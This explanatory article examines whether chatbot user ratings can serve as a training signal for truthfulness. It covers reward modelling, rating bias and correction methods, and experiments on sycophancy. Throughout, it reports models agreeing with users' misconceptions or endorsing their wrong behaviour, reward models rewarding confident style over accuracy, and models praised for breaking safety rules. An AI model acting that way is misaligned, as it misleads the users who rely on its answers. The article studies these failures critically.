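# User ratings as a training signal for truthfulness in AI models

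## What a user rating records and how it becomes a reward

Companies that run AI chatbots ask users to judge the answers, usually with a pair of thumb buttons under each one. Some services also occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. A *user rating* is such a judgment by the person who asked for the answer. Developers use ratings to compare models and sometimes to train them, as OpenAI and Meta have both done. Ratings cost almost nothing to collect and come from real use. Whether they can teach a model truthfulness, meaning a tendency to give accurate answers and avoid false or unsupported claims, depends on what people are judging when they rate an answer.

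Suppose someone asks a chatbot when Swiss women got the vote in national elections. The chatbot says 1959, after a nationwide referendum. In fact, the all-male electorate voted no in that referendum, and women didn't get the vote until 1971. The user doesn't know this. The answer reads well and seems to settle the matter, so she presses thumbs-up, and the company logs her question and the false answer with a positive rating.

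Ratings can train a model to be truthful only if three conditions hold. The user must be able to tell whether the answer is right. Her rating must reflect that judgment rather than her gratitude or her pleasure at having her own view confirmed. And the model must learn accuracy from the ratings, rather than some other feature that highly rated answers share. In the Swiss case, the first condition fails because the user can't tell whether the answer is right. A historian who spots the error might still give a thumbs-up because the page is polite and otherwise useful, and then the second condition fails. Even if every rater were expert and candid, a model could learn from their ratings that precise dates in a confident tone are rated highly, and then supply precise dates whether or not they are right.

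### Thumbs, votes and follow-up messages

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records one bit of information about one answer, without a reason. A side-by-side vote ranks two answers to the same question. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that the "chosen" answer in such data is often not correct. Both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one may just be clearer or less wrong. Sometimes the two answers barely differ, as in a pair Lambert reproduces that ChatGPT once offered him. Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, lets them declare a tie.

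Researchers also infer ratings from what users type next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and supplies a correction, or asks for something the answer left out. A message like "no, that vote failed, it was 1971" is far more useful than a thumbs-down because it identifies the error. Many messages are less useful. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model learns from user reactions, and the instruction for interpreting them is to treat thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence as no clear verdict.

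Cruder signals have a longer history. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used logs from BlenderBot, a chatbot for social conversation, to train classifiers that predicted how a person would react to a reply. The bot then drafted 20 replies and kept the one with the highest predicted score. Scoring replies by the chance that the person would write back raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, while scoring them by the chance of a joyful response of at least five words lowered it to 8.5%. Both scores are plausible proxies for user satisfaction, but neither involved checking facts.

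### Users and annotators

Much of the research on human feedback concerns annotators, who are paid to judge answers under instructions. They differ from users in ways that matter for truthfulness. Lambert describes the instructions as long documents full of corner cases and priorities, and buyers expect to discard much of the data from early batches while the annotators learn the job. On one of his sample scales, the top mark is for an answer that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful". Users get no such scale, so each user decides what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down means.

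A user can judge better than any annotator whether a response served her purpose, such as whether the code ran or the letter sounds like her. But she is often badly placed to judge whether a factual answer is true, since people tend to ask about things they don't know. A company can hire annotators with relevant expertise and pay them to look things up.

The user has a stake in the answer because she will act on it, but she may discover a mistake only weeks after rating. She also gains little by rating. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, attribute the scarcity of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. An annotator is paid to rate but has no personal use for the answer. Pay doesn't guarantee accurate ratings either, and Lambert leaves open whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own tastes.

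He also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should be the one who judges the answers, a question he credits to the AI researcher John Schulman. Separating the two roles might guard against sycophancy, which is agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or sound judgment call for correction. A company can assign the roles to different annotators, but it can't separate them in user ratings because the rater is the person who asked.

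### From ratings to reward

A rating applies to one answer that already exists. Training needs scores for answers that nobody has rated, and the usual way to get them is a reward model, a model that learns from ratings to predict how well people will rate an answer. For side-by-side votes, Lambert gives the standard recipe, which rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a voter prefers A to B is

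$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by 0.5, it gives $1/(1 + e^{-0.5}) = 1/1.607$, so about 62% of voters should prefer A. A lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the predicted split, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score and is not the probability that an answer is true.

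To fit the reward model, the developer uses the formula in reverse, inferring scores from votes. For each recorded vote, training adjusts the model to reduce $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. When A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, this loss is 0.47 for a vote for A and 0.97 for a vote for B, so less probable votes change the scores more. Over many votes on the same pair, the gap between the scores settles where the predicted share of votes for A matches the actual share.

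In a hypothetical vote on the Swiss question, 100 people choose between a cautious answer with the right date and a confident answer with the wrong one. Thirty of them know the date and vote for the right answer. If the other 70 split evenly, the right answer wins by 65 to 35, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.62 higher. Ignorance alone therefore weakens the signal without reversing it. The signal reverses if enough of the people who don't know the date favor the wrong answer. If 56 of those 70 choose the confident answer, it wins by 56 to 44, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.24 higher.

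Thumbs ratings rarely come in pairs, because each user has usually seen only one answer to her question. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from single answers labelled good or bad, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of thumbs-up answers and lowers that of thumbs-down answers, relative to the starting model. The adjustments shrink once an answer's probability has moved well beyond a baseline.

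Once developers have a reward model, they can run reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. They measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average amount by which the chatbot's log-probability for its own answers exceeds the frozen copy's. An answer that the starting model would almost never have produced needs a very high score to outweigh the penalty. This keeps the chatbot from producing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. It does much less to prevent a false date in a fluent answer, which the starting model may have been quite likely to write anyway.

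### Which answers get rated

Most answers get no rating. Nam and colleagues analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant. Of some 36,000 turns, about 200 (0.6%) got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developers' next messages showed a reaction more often, usually a negative one, with about 7% of turns negative in tone and 1% positive. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Of 10,000 sampled follow-up messages, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. A manual check of a smaller sample found that most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

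Praise isn't this scarce everywhere. In a large 2025 study of ChatGPT use, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones by the middle of that year, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Differences in users, models and classifiers may explain some of the gap. The ratio was 7 to 1 in conversations about self-expression and lowest in multimedia and technical help, so the subject of a conversation partly predicts its rating. A reward model can therefore learn to recognise the type of task instead of the quality of the answer. Meta's engineers had this problem with thumbs ratings, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026).

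The users who rate answers are not a random sample. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy the user, and one in ten unhappy users rates the answer but only one in a hundred happy users does. The log will contain 20 thumbs down and 8 thumbs up, an approval rate of 29% for a system that satisfies 80% of its users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a real deployment where the raw figure was 34% and the corrected one was 83%. The paper's own correction groups conversations by topic and uses rough prior knowledge of how often users give each kind of rating. On simulated feedback, its estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average. Without that prior knowledge, the statistical models were still off by 22 to 33 points.

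Even a perfect correction of this kind recovers only the share of answers that people would find satisfactory, which would include the Swiss answer. Nam and colleagues express the same reservation about their own measure, because a developer may be pleased with plausible code that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct reply that she doesn't understand.

Some ratings favour the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations turn by turn and found that complaints were common in the later turns and praise was rare. Some of the praise came from users who were coaxing a model into breaking its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Peng and colleagues found complaints about refusals that were correct. They used a language model to find and fix about 572 such labels, roughly 0.3% of a training set of some 186,000. With the fix, their smaller reward model preferred the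 refusal in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without it. But the fix also pushed the model towards the opposite fault, as its accuracy in preferring the helpful answer to harmless requests fell from 97% to 72%.

Training on follow-up messages has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues tried it on two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. KTO with WildChat feedback raised Mistral's score from 3.09 to 5.08 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. Vicuna's score barely changed there (6.09 to 6.15) and fell from 26.0 to 24.3 on WildBench, which has longer and harder tasks. The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each criticised answer to address the complaint, then trained the small models on the rewrites. Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench after this training, compared with 6.38 after training on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to the same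 questions. On WildBench, the rewrites led to a lower score than the fresh answers (23.4 against 28.0), and fresh answers to randomly chosen questions did slightly better still. One possible explanation, according to Liu and colleagues, is that learning to guess at unspoken wishes makes a model less careful with clear instructions. GPT-4 marked both tests for general quality, so the scores are weak evidence about accuracy.

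Peng and colleagues had more success after heavier cleaning. They discarded neutral follow-up messages, graded the rest from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained reward models to predict the grade. Their larger model scored 69.7% on the hard portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the factual answer despite distracting style and length. The best of the eight conventional reward models they compared scored 62.8%. On a separate test of correctness, the lead was smaller, 65.6% to 64.4%. They attribute the result to real users complaining about long-winded wrong answers, which suggests that follow-up messages carry some information about accuracy once a language model has filtered them. They then used the reward model to train a chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B. Its score rose from 55.7 to 63.5 on Arena Hard, a test of open-ended answers, and from 83.6% to 87.9%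 on school mathematics. It gained less than one point on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

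## Testing ratings against checked answers

A company can find out whether users rate accurate answers higher by checking a sample of answers and comparing the ratings of the right and wrong ones. The approval rate alone isn't enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of ratings were positive in a sample of about 43,000 thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude from October 2024. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) reports 85% for a tool that summarises scientific papers. Neither figure shows how many of the praised answers were correct.

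### Drawing and checking the sample

The sample should come from all the chatbot's answers, including unrated ones, because people who rate may differ from people who don't. But a simple random sample would contain very few rated answers. At the rate Nam and colleagues found among Google developers, 1,000 random answers would include about six with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A more practical method is to sample randomly within each group (thumbs-up, thumbs-down and unrated) and weight the results by each group's share of all answers.

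Many answers contain no factual claims to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found factual claims in only 12 of the responses, nine of which had at least one error. At that rate, a company would have to sample about 2,000 answers to get 500 that it could check. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers, invented book titles attributed to real authors, and dubious statistics that reputable reference works also repeat. A quick search would miss some of these. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors.

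The checkers should not see the user's rating or, ideally, know who wrote the answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked physicians to grade medical answers by doctors and by GPT-3. Physicians who knew the source gave the AI answers significantly lower marks for accuracy, while those who didn't graded the two sets about the same.

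Checkers also need a narrow question. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. One remedy is to check an answer sentence by sentence, as Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues did in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) for ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Their two labellers agreed only moderately at first, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the score rose to 0.83 after they refined their definitions. The labelling took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer.

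AI can speed up the checking, but it can also introduce errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for people checking AI answers against a document. Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both saved time, but the explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A language model can also make mistakes when it does all the checking. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), revisions based on users' complaints fixed the problem more often than revisions made without them, yet a strong AI judge often failed to recognise the better answer. A company that treated such a judge's verdicts as correct would dismiss valid complaints as noise.

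### What a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down are worth

Suppose a check of 1,000 rated answers shows that 800 are right. Users gave a thumbs-up to 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Of the 880 answers with a thumbs-up, 720 (81.8%) are right. The rate for all answers is 80%, so a thumbs-up adds very little information. Of the 120 answers with a thumbs-down, 80 (66.7%) are right.

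The same result follows from the *likelihood ratio*, which is how common a rating is among right answers divided by how common it is among wrong ones. Multiplying the odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{rating})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rating})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{rating} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{rating} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

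The odds start at 4 to 1. A thumbs-up has a ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and raises the odds to 4.5 to 1. A thumbs-down has a ratio of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and lowers them to 2 to 1. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

A thumbs-down is more informative than a thumbs-up here because users approve of most answers, right or wrong. If 80% of wrong answers get a thumbs-up, a thumbs-up can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, even if users like every right answer. A thumbs-down has no such limit and could reduce the odds to zero. A thumbs-up would be more informative if users were hard to please. If they liked 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a thumbs-up would double the odds and a thumbs-down would barely change them.

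Even so, two-thirds of the disliked answers in the example are right. People dislike correct answers for many reasons. Among the written complaints about Scholar QA, the most common was a request for more detail, followed by incorrect or missing references. The share of disliked answers that are right grows as models improve. If 98% of answers were right and users disliked right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, 96% of disliked answers would be right.

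Real ratings show a similar imbalance between praise and complaint. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged 82.5% of the BlenderBot 3 messages users hadn't rated to be good, compared with 89.7% of those users liked. Among disliked messages, the figure was 38.4% when the user's reason was "off topic", 53.2% for "nonsensical" and 70.5% for "other". Compared with no rating, a like multiplied the odds that a message was good by about 1.8, while an "off topic" complaint divided them by more than 7. A thumbs-down with a reason is therefore much more informative than one without. However, the crowdworkers judged whether a message was good, which is a looser standard than whether it was true.

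### Repeating the test by topic and difficulty

Comparing the ratings of right and wrong answers across all questions can mislead, because users may be happier with answers to the kinds of question that models tend to get right. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and the chatbot gets 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Users like 95% of the answers to easy questions and 70% of the answers to hard ones, whether or not the answers are correct. Overall, right answers then get a thumbs-up 86% of the time and wrong answers 72%. That gap is wider than in the first example, even though users noticed no errors. A reward model could learn from these ratings which questions are easy, but not which of two answers to a hard question is right.

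The remedy is to compare right and wrong answers within each topic and level of difficulty, but this takes many more checks. With 500 checked and rated answers, of which 100 are wrong, a ten-point gap in approval has a margin of error of about ±8 points. If the company splits the answers evenly across ten topics, the margin within each topic grows to about ±26 points. A few broad groups, chosen in advance, will usually be more useful than many narrow ones.

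### When more raters help

When many people rate the same answer, their individual mistakes will cancel out if they err independently. With the approval rates from the table, 100 independent users would give a right answer about 90 thumbs-up and a wrong one about 80. Counting every answer with more than 85 as right would correctly sort over nine in ten of each kind. A majority vote would not separate them, since most users approve of both right and wrong answers.

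Now suppose that all users make the same mistakes. No user can spot the errors in four out of five wrong answers, but every user spots the errors in the rest. They also all dislike the same tenth of the right answers. The approval rates are still 90% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, but each answer now gets either 100 thumbs-up or none, so 99 of its 100 ratings add no information.

A misconception that most users share is worse, because additional ratings make the wrong answer look more certain. In the hypothetical vote on Swiss women's suffrage, 56% of people chose the answer with the wrong date. A majority of 101 such voters would choose it about 89% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always would.

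Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), people and language models assigned themes to passages of text, and an expert compared their choices without knowing who had made them. For several themes, the people largely agreed with one another, but the expert more often sided with the models. In an audit of ratings, the most revealing cases are wrong answers that nearly everyone liked, because collecting more ratings won't correct the error.

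### Correcting many ratings with a few checks

In the table, the approval rate is 88% and the true accuracy is 80%. A company with a large set of ratings and a small checked sample can correct for this kind of gap. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the general method. Treat each rating as a prediction $f$ that the answer is right, with 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer really is right and 0 if it isn't. With $N$ ratings in the large set and $n$ checked answers, the estimated accuracy is

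$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (f_j - Y_j)$$

The first term is the average prediction in the large set, and the second is the average error in the checked sample. Suppose the ratings predict that 88% of all answers are right. For 500 checked answers, they predict 87%, but only 79% are right. The ratings overestimate accuracy in the sample by 8 points, so the corrected estimate for all answers is 88 − 8 = 80%.

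This removes the bias no matter how poor the ratings are, as long as the checked answers are a random sample of the large set. It doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. With the approval rates in the table, the margin of error would be about ±3.5 points using the 500 checked answers alone and about ±4.2 using the corrected estimate, so the company would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the ratings.

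*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by giving the predictions a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and 0 ignores the ratings. The best weight here is about 0.15, which gives an estimate of 79.2% and brings the margin back to about ±3.5 points.

The ratings contribute so little because they barely predict accuracy. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of checks needed by about $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that they explain. In the example $R^2$ is 1.5%, so a large set of ratings would save about eight checks out of 500. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found the same limit when using language models to predict workers' ratings. The best $R^2$ was 8.5%, enough to narrow the margin of error by at most 4.3%. Replacing the models' predictions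 with a single constant, fitted to the workers' ratings, gave an average that was about as close, so an accurate corrected average doesn't show that the individual predictions are accurate.

Developers can check answers once and then estimate accuracy in later months from the approval rate, but small errors in that rate can greatly change the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for AI judges that also works for users. If $p$ is the overall approval rate, $a$ the rate for right answers and $b$ the rate for wrong ones, then accuracy is $(p-b)/(a-b)$. In the example this is $(0.88-0.80)/(0.90-0.80)$, or 80%. If approval rose by one point, to 89%, the formula would put accuracy at 90%, because the narrow gap between $a$ and $b$ magnifies any error in $p$ tenfold. In simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026),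 with judges that were right 60% of the time, the formula's margins of error were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

The shortcut also requires $a$ and $b$ to stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that if the checked answers differ from the later ones, the resulting bias may go undetected. If a new model's mistakes were more persuasive, approval would rise, and the formula would show an improvement in accuracy even if there were none. Each new model therefore needs its own sample of checked answers.

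### How well people's judgments have matched the truth

The largest recent test suggests that people barely notice when an answer is wrong. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and its answer, which was either right or wrong. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answers contained serious errors, such as advice to water the plant every day and a starting dose five times too high.

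Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average on a five-point scale, and wrong answers at 3.63. The researchers also asked for an overall impression of the chatbot, which is closer to a thumbs rating. Impressions were only 0.12 standard deviations better after a right answer than after a wrong one. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct and asked again, the gap grew to 2.40 standard deviations. With gaps of these sizes, a person shown a right answer would have a better impression than a person shown a wrong one about 53% of the time before the reveal and about 95% of the time after it.

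People evidently care about accuracy once they know whether an answer is correct. The second question may exaggerate how much they care, since it included an explicit instruction to consider correctness. The participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves, and a gardener might have been a better judge of the plant advice.

Older studies found somewhat larger differences. Shekar and colleagues asked 96 laypeople whether medical answers were valid. They said yes to 95% of the GPT-3 answers that physicians had graded as highly accurate and to 87% of those graded as less accurate. The likelihood ratios for these ratings resemble those in the invented example: 1.09 for "valid" and 0.38 for "not valid". Physicians had graded 56% of all the AI answers as highly accurate. A layperson's rating of "valid" raises the chance that an answer is in that group to 58%, and "not valid" lowers it to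 33%. The physicians knew that an AI had written the answers, so their grades may have been too harsh.

Kabir and colleagues also collected ratings from 12 programmers, who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The programmers could search the web and run the code, but had only 20 minutes for up to eight questions. They failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time, but five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study (62.5%) were wrong to begin with. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference could be due to chance. The study used the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the error rates are out of date.

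*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured reliance, meaning whether people adopted a chatbot's answer and whether they checked it first. Reliance is separate from how people rate an answer. The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. They could look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted non-AI sources on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answer. People who trusted chatbots checked less, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot checked more.

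These habits complicate the use of ratings, because a thumbs-up is logged the same way whether the user checks every answer or none. Checking didn't reliably help either, since people who visited more non-AI pages were no more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had picked questions on which search results are often misleading, so checking may work better on ordinary questions.

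## Do users reward agreement?

If users barely notice whether an answer is right, their ratings must mostly depend on other things. Agreement is an obvious candidate, because people often put their own opinion into the question. Suppose the user in the Swiss example had written, "Swiss women got the vote in 1959, didn't they?" The chatbot can confirm the date or correct it. She may prefer confirmation because she enjoys being right or because she believes the date is accurate, and in both cases the company records a thumbs-up for a false date.

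### Early evidence from preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. It records which of two answers crowdworkers found more helpful. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the crowdworkers' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, using a weighted sum of features as the difference between the two scores:

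$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much the feature counts. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data did.

No single feature had a large effect. With all else equal, having more of one feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to at most about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and these two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

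The researchers tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. Each time, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user without explanation, another corrected her and explained why, and a third agreed with her. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 drafts of each and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

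The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception above corrections with no explanation 95% of the time, which may be partly because those corrections were so short. It usually scored explained corrections above the agreeing answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

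The experiment tested whether a persuasive falsehood can fool crowdworkers who had not stated the misconception themselves and could not look anything up. It didn't test whether people enjoy hearing that they are right. Users who already hold a misconception may be harder to persuade that it is false.

### Experiments with personal advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026) tested people who did have something at stake. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

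The researchers studied users' preferences separately, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher. In the live chat and the first imagined-dispute experiment, sycophancy also raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 6 to 8% and in its integrity by 6 to 9%, and it raised willingness to use the chatbot again by 13%. The sycophantic replies also made participants more certain that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

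In the live chat, the sycophantic chatbot's average quality rating was 0.46 points higher than the critical one's on a seven-point scale. The paper's margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. In a random pair of people, one from each group, the person who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot would therefore have given the higher rating about 59% of the time. The comparable figure for right and wrong answers in the experiment by Warren and colleagues was 53%. The two experiments are too different for a strict comparison, but agreement seems to affect ratings at least as much as accuracy does.

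In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on rated quality, so a warm tone doesn't explain the result. Participants frequently described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so some may have mistaken agreement for good judgment.

All of this evidence concerns personal conflicts, not factual questions. Being told you treated a friend badly is more painful than being told you have a date wrong, and you can't look up whether the criticism is true. The experiments also left out a neutral reply, because people often read neutral replies as endorsements. The results may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for agreement.

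A later set of experiments did include a neutral chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss personal matters with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with the user, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged the user's views. Asked which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of people chose the agreeable one, whereas a third would have done so by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

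In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel validated. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. People can apparently distinguish how a conversation made them feel from how informative it was, but a thumbs-up rating combines both judgments.

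There may also be a limit to how much agreement people reward. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same model. Participants rated a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement 0.64 points lower for satisfaction than the ordinary version, on a five-point scale. It also scored 0.78 lower for respect and 0.52 lower for trust. But the other two versions, which were instructed to be sycophantic, scored no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time in separate tests. Making an agreeable chatbot less agreeable might therefore lower its ratings much more than making it more agreeable would raise them.

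In another test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the more sycophantic of the other two. The human participants never saw these exchanges, so their ratings don't show that they would rate a chatbot lower for correcting a factual error. The accuracy-first instructions also told the model to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

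### When agreement is appropriate

If a user says that Swiss women got the vote in 1971, the chatbot should agree because the date is correct. A test for sycophancy has to distinguish this from agreeing with a user who wrongly says 1959. Earlier analyses of preference data often failed to make this distinction.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, describes a grader built for this purpose. A language model first labels each claim a user makes as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the chatbot's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting counts as inappropriate agreement, even if the chatbot never says "you're right". For example, writing a speech around the 1959 date would count.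 Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that most of them had considered acceptable, so it probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is.

The researchers applied the grader to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, a voting site now called Arena, visitors voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. For each dataset, they calculated an *agreement gap*, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In Chatbot Arena, the shares were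 28.4% and 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The remaining pairs were ties.

| Agreement gap, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid claims from users open to correction | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

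Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, preferred answers were also 4.1 points less likely to contain inappropriate pushback, so users there disliked being wrongly contradicted about twice as much as they liked being wrongly agreed with.

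The exception is invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a tenant's claim that a bad landlord deserves a flood of fake reviews. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer to such claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The users' attitude also mattered. Chatbot Arena users who were wrong but seemed open to correction favoured the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. Defensive users generally had a stronger preference for agreement.

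Small groups make some of these figures uncertain. The researchers reported any group with more than 100 pairs, and a gap based on 100 pairs would have a margin of error of about ±13 points. With that margin, a gap of 23.4 would still be clearly above zero, but a gap of −3.5 would not be clearly below it. The overall gaps were also positive in all three datasets when the researchers used two other language models as graders, but those models' judgments of which answer in a pair was more agreeable often differed from the first grader's.

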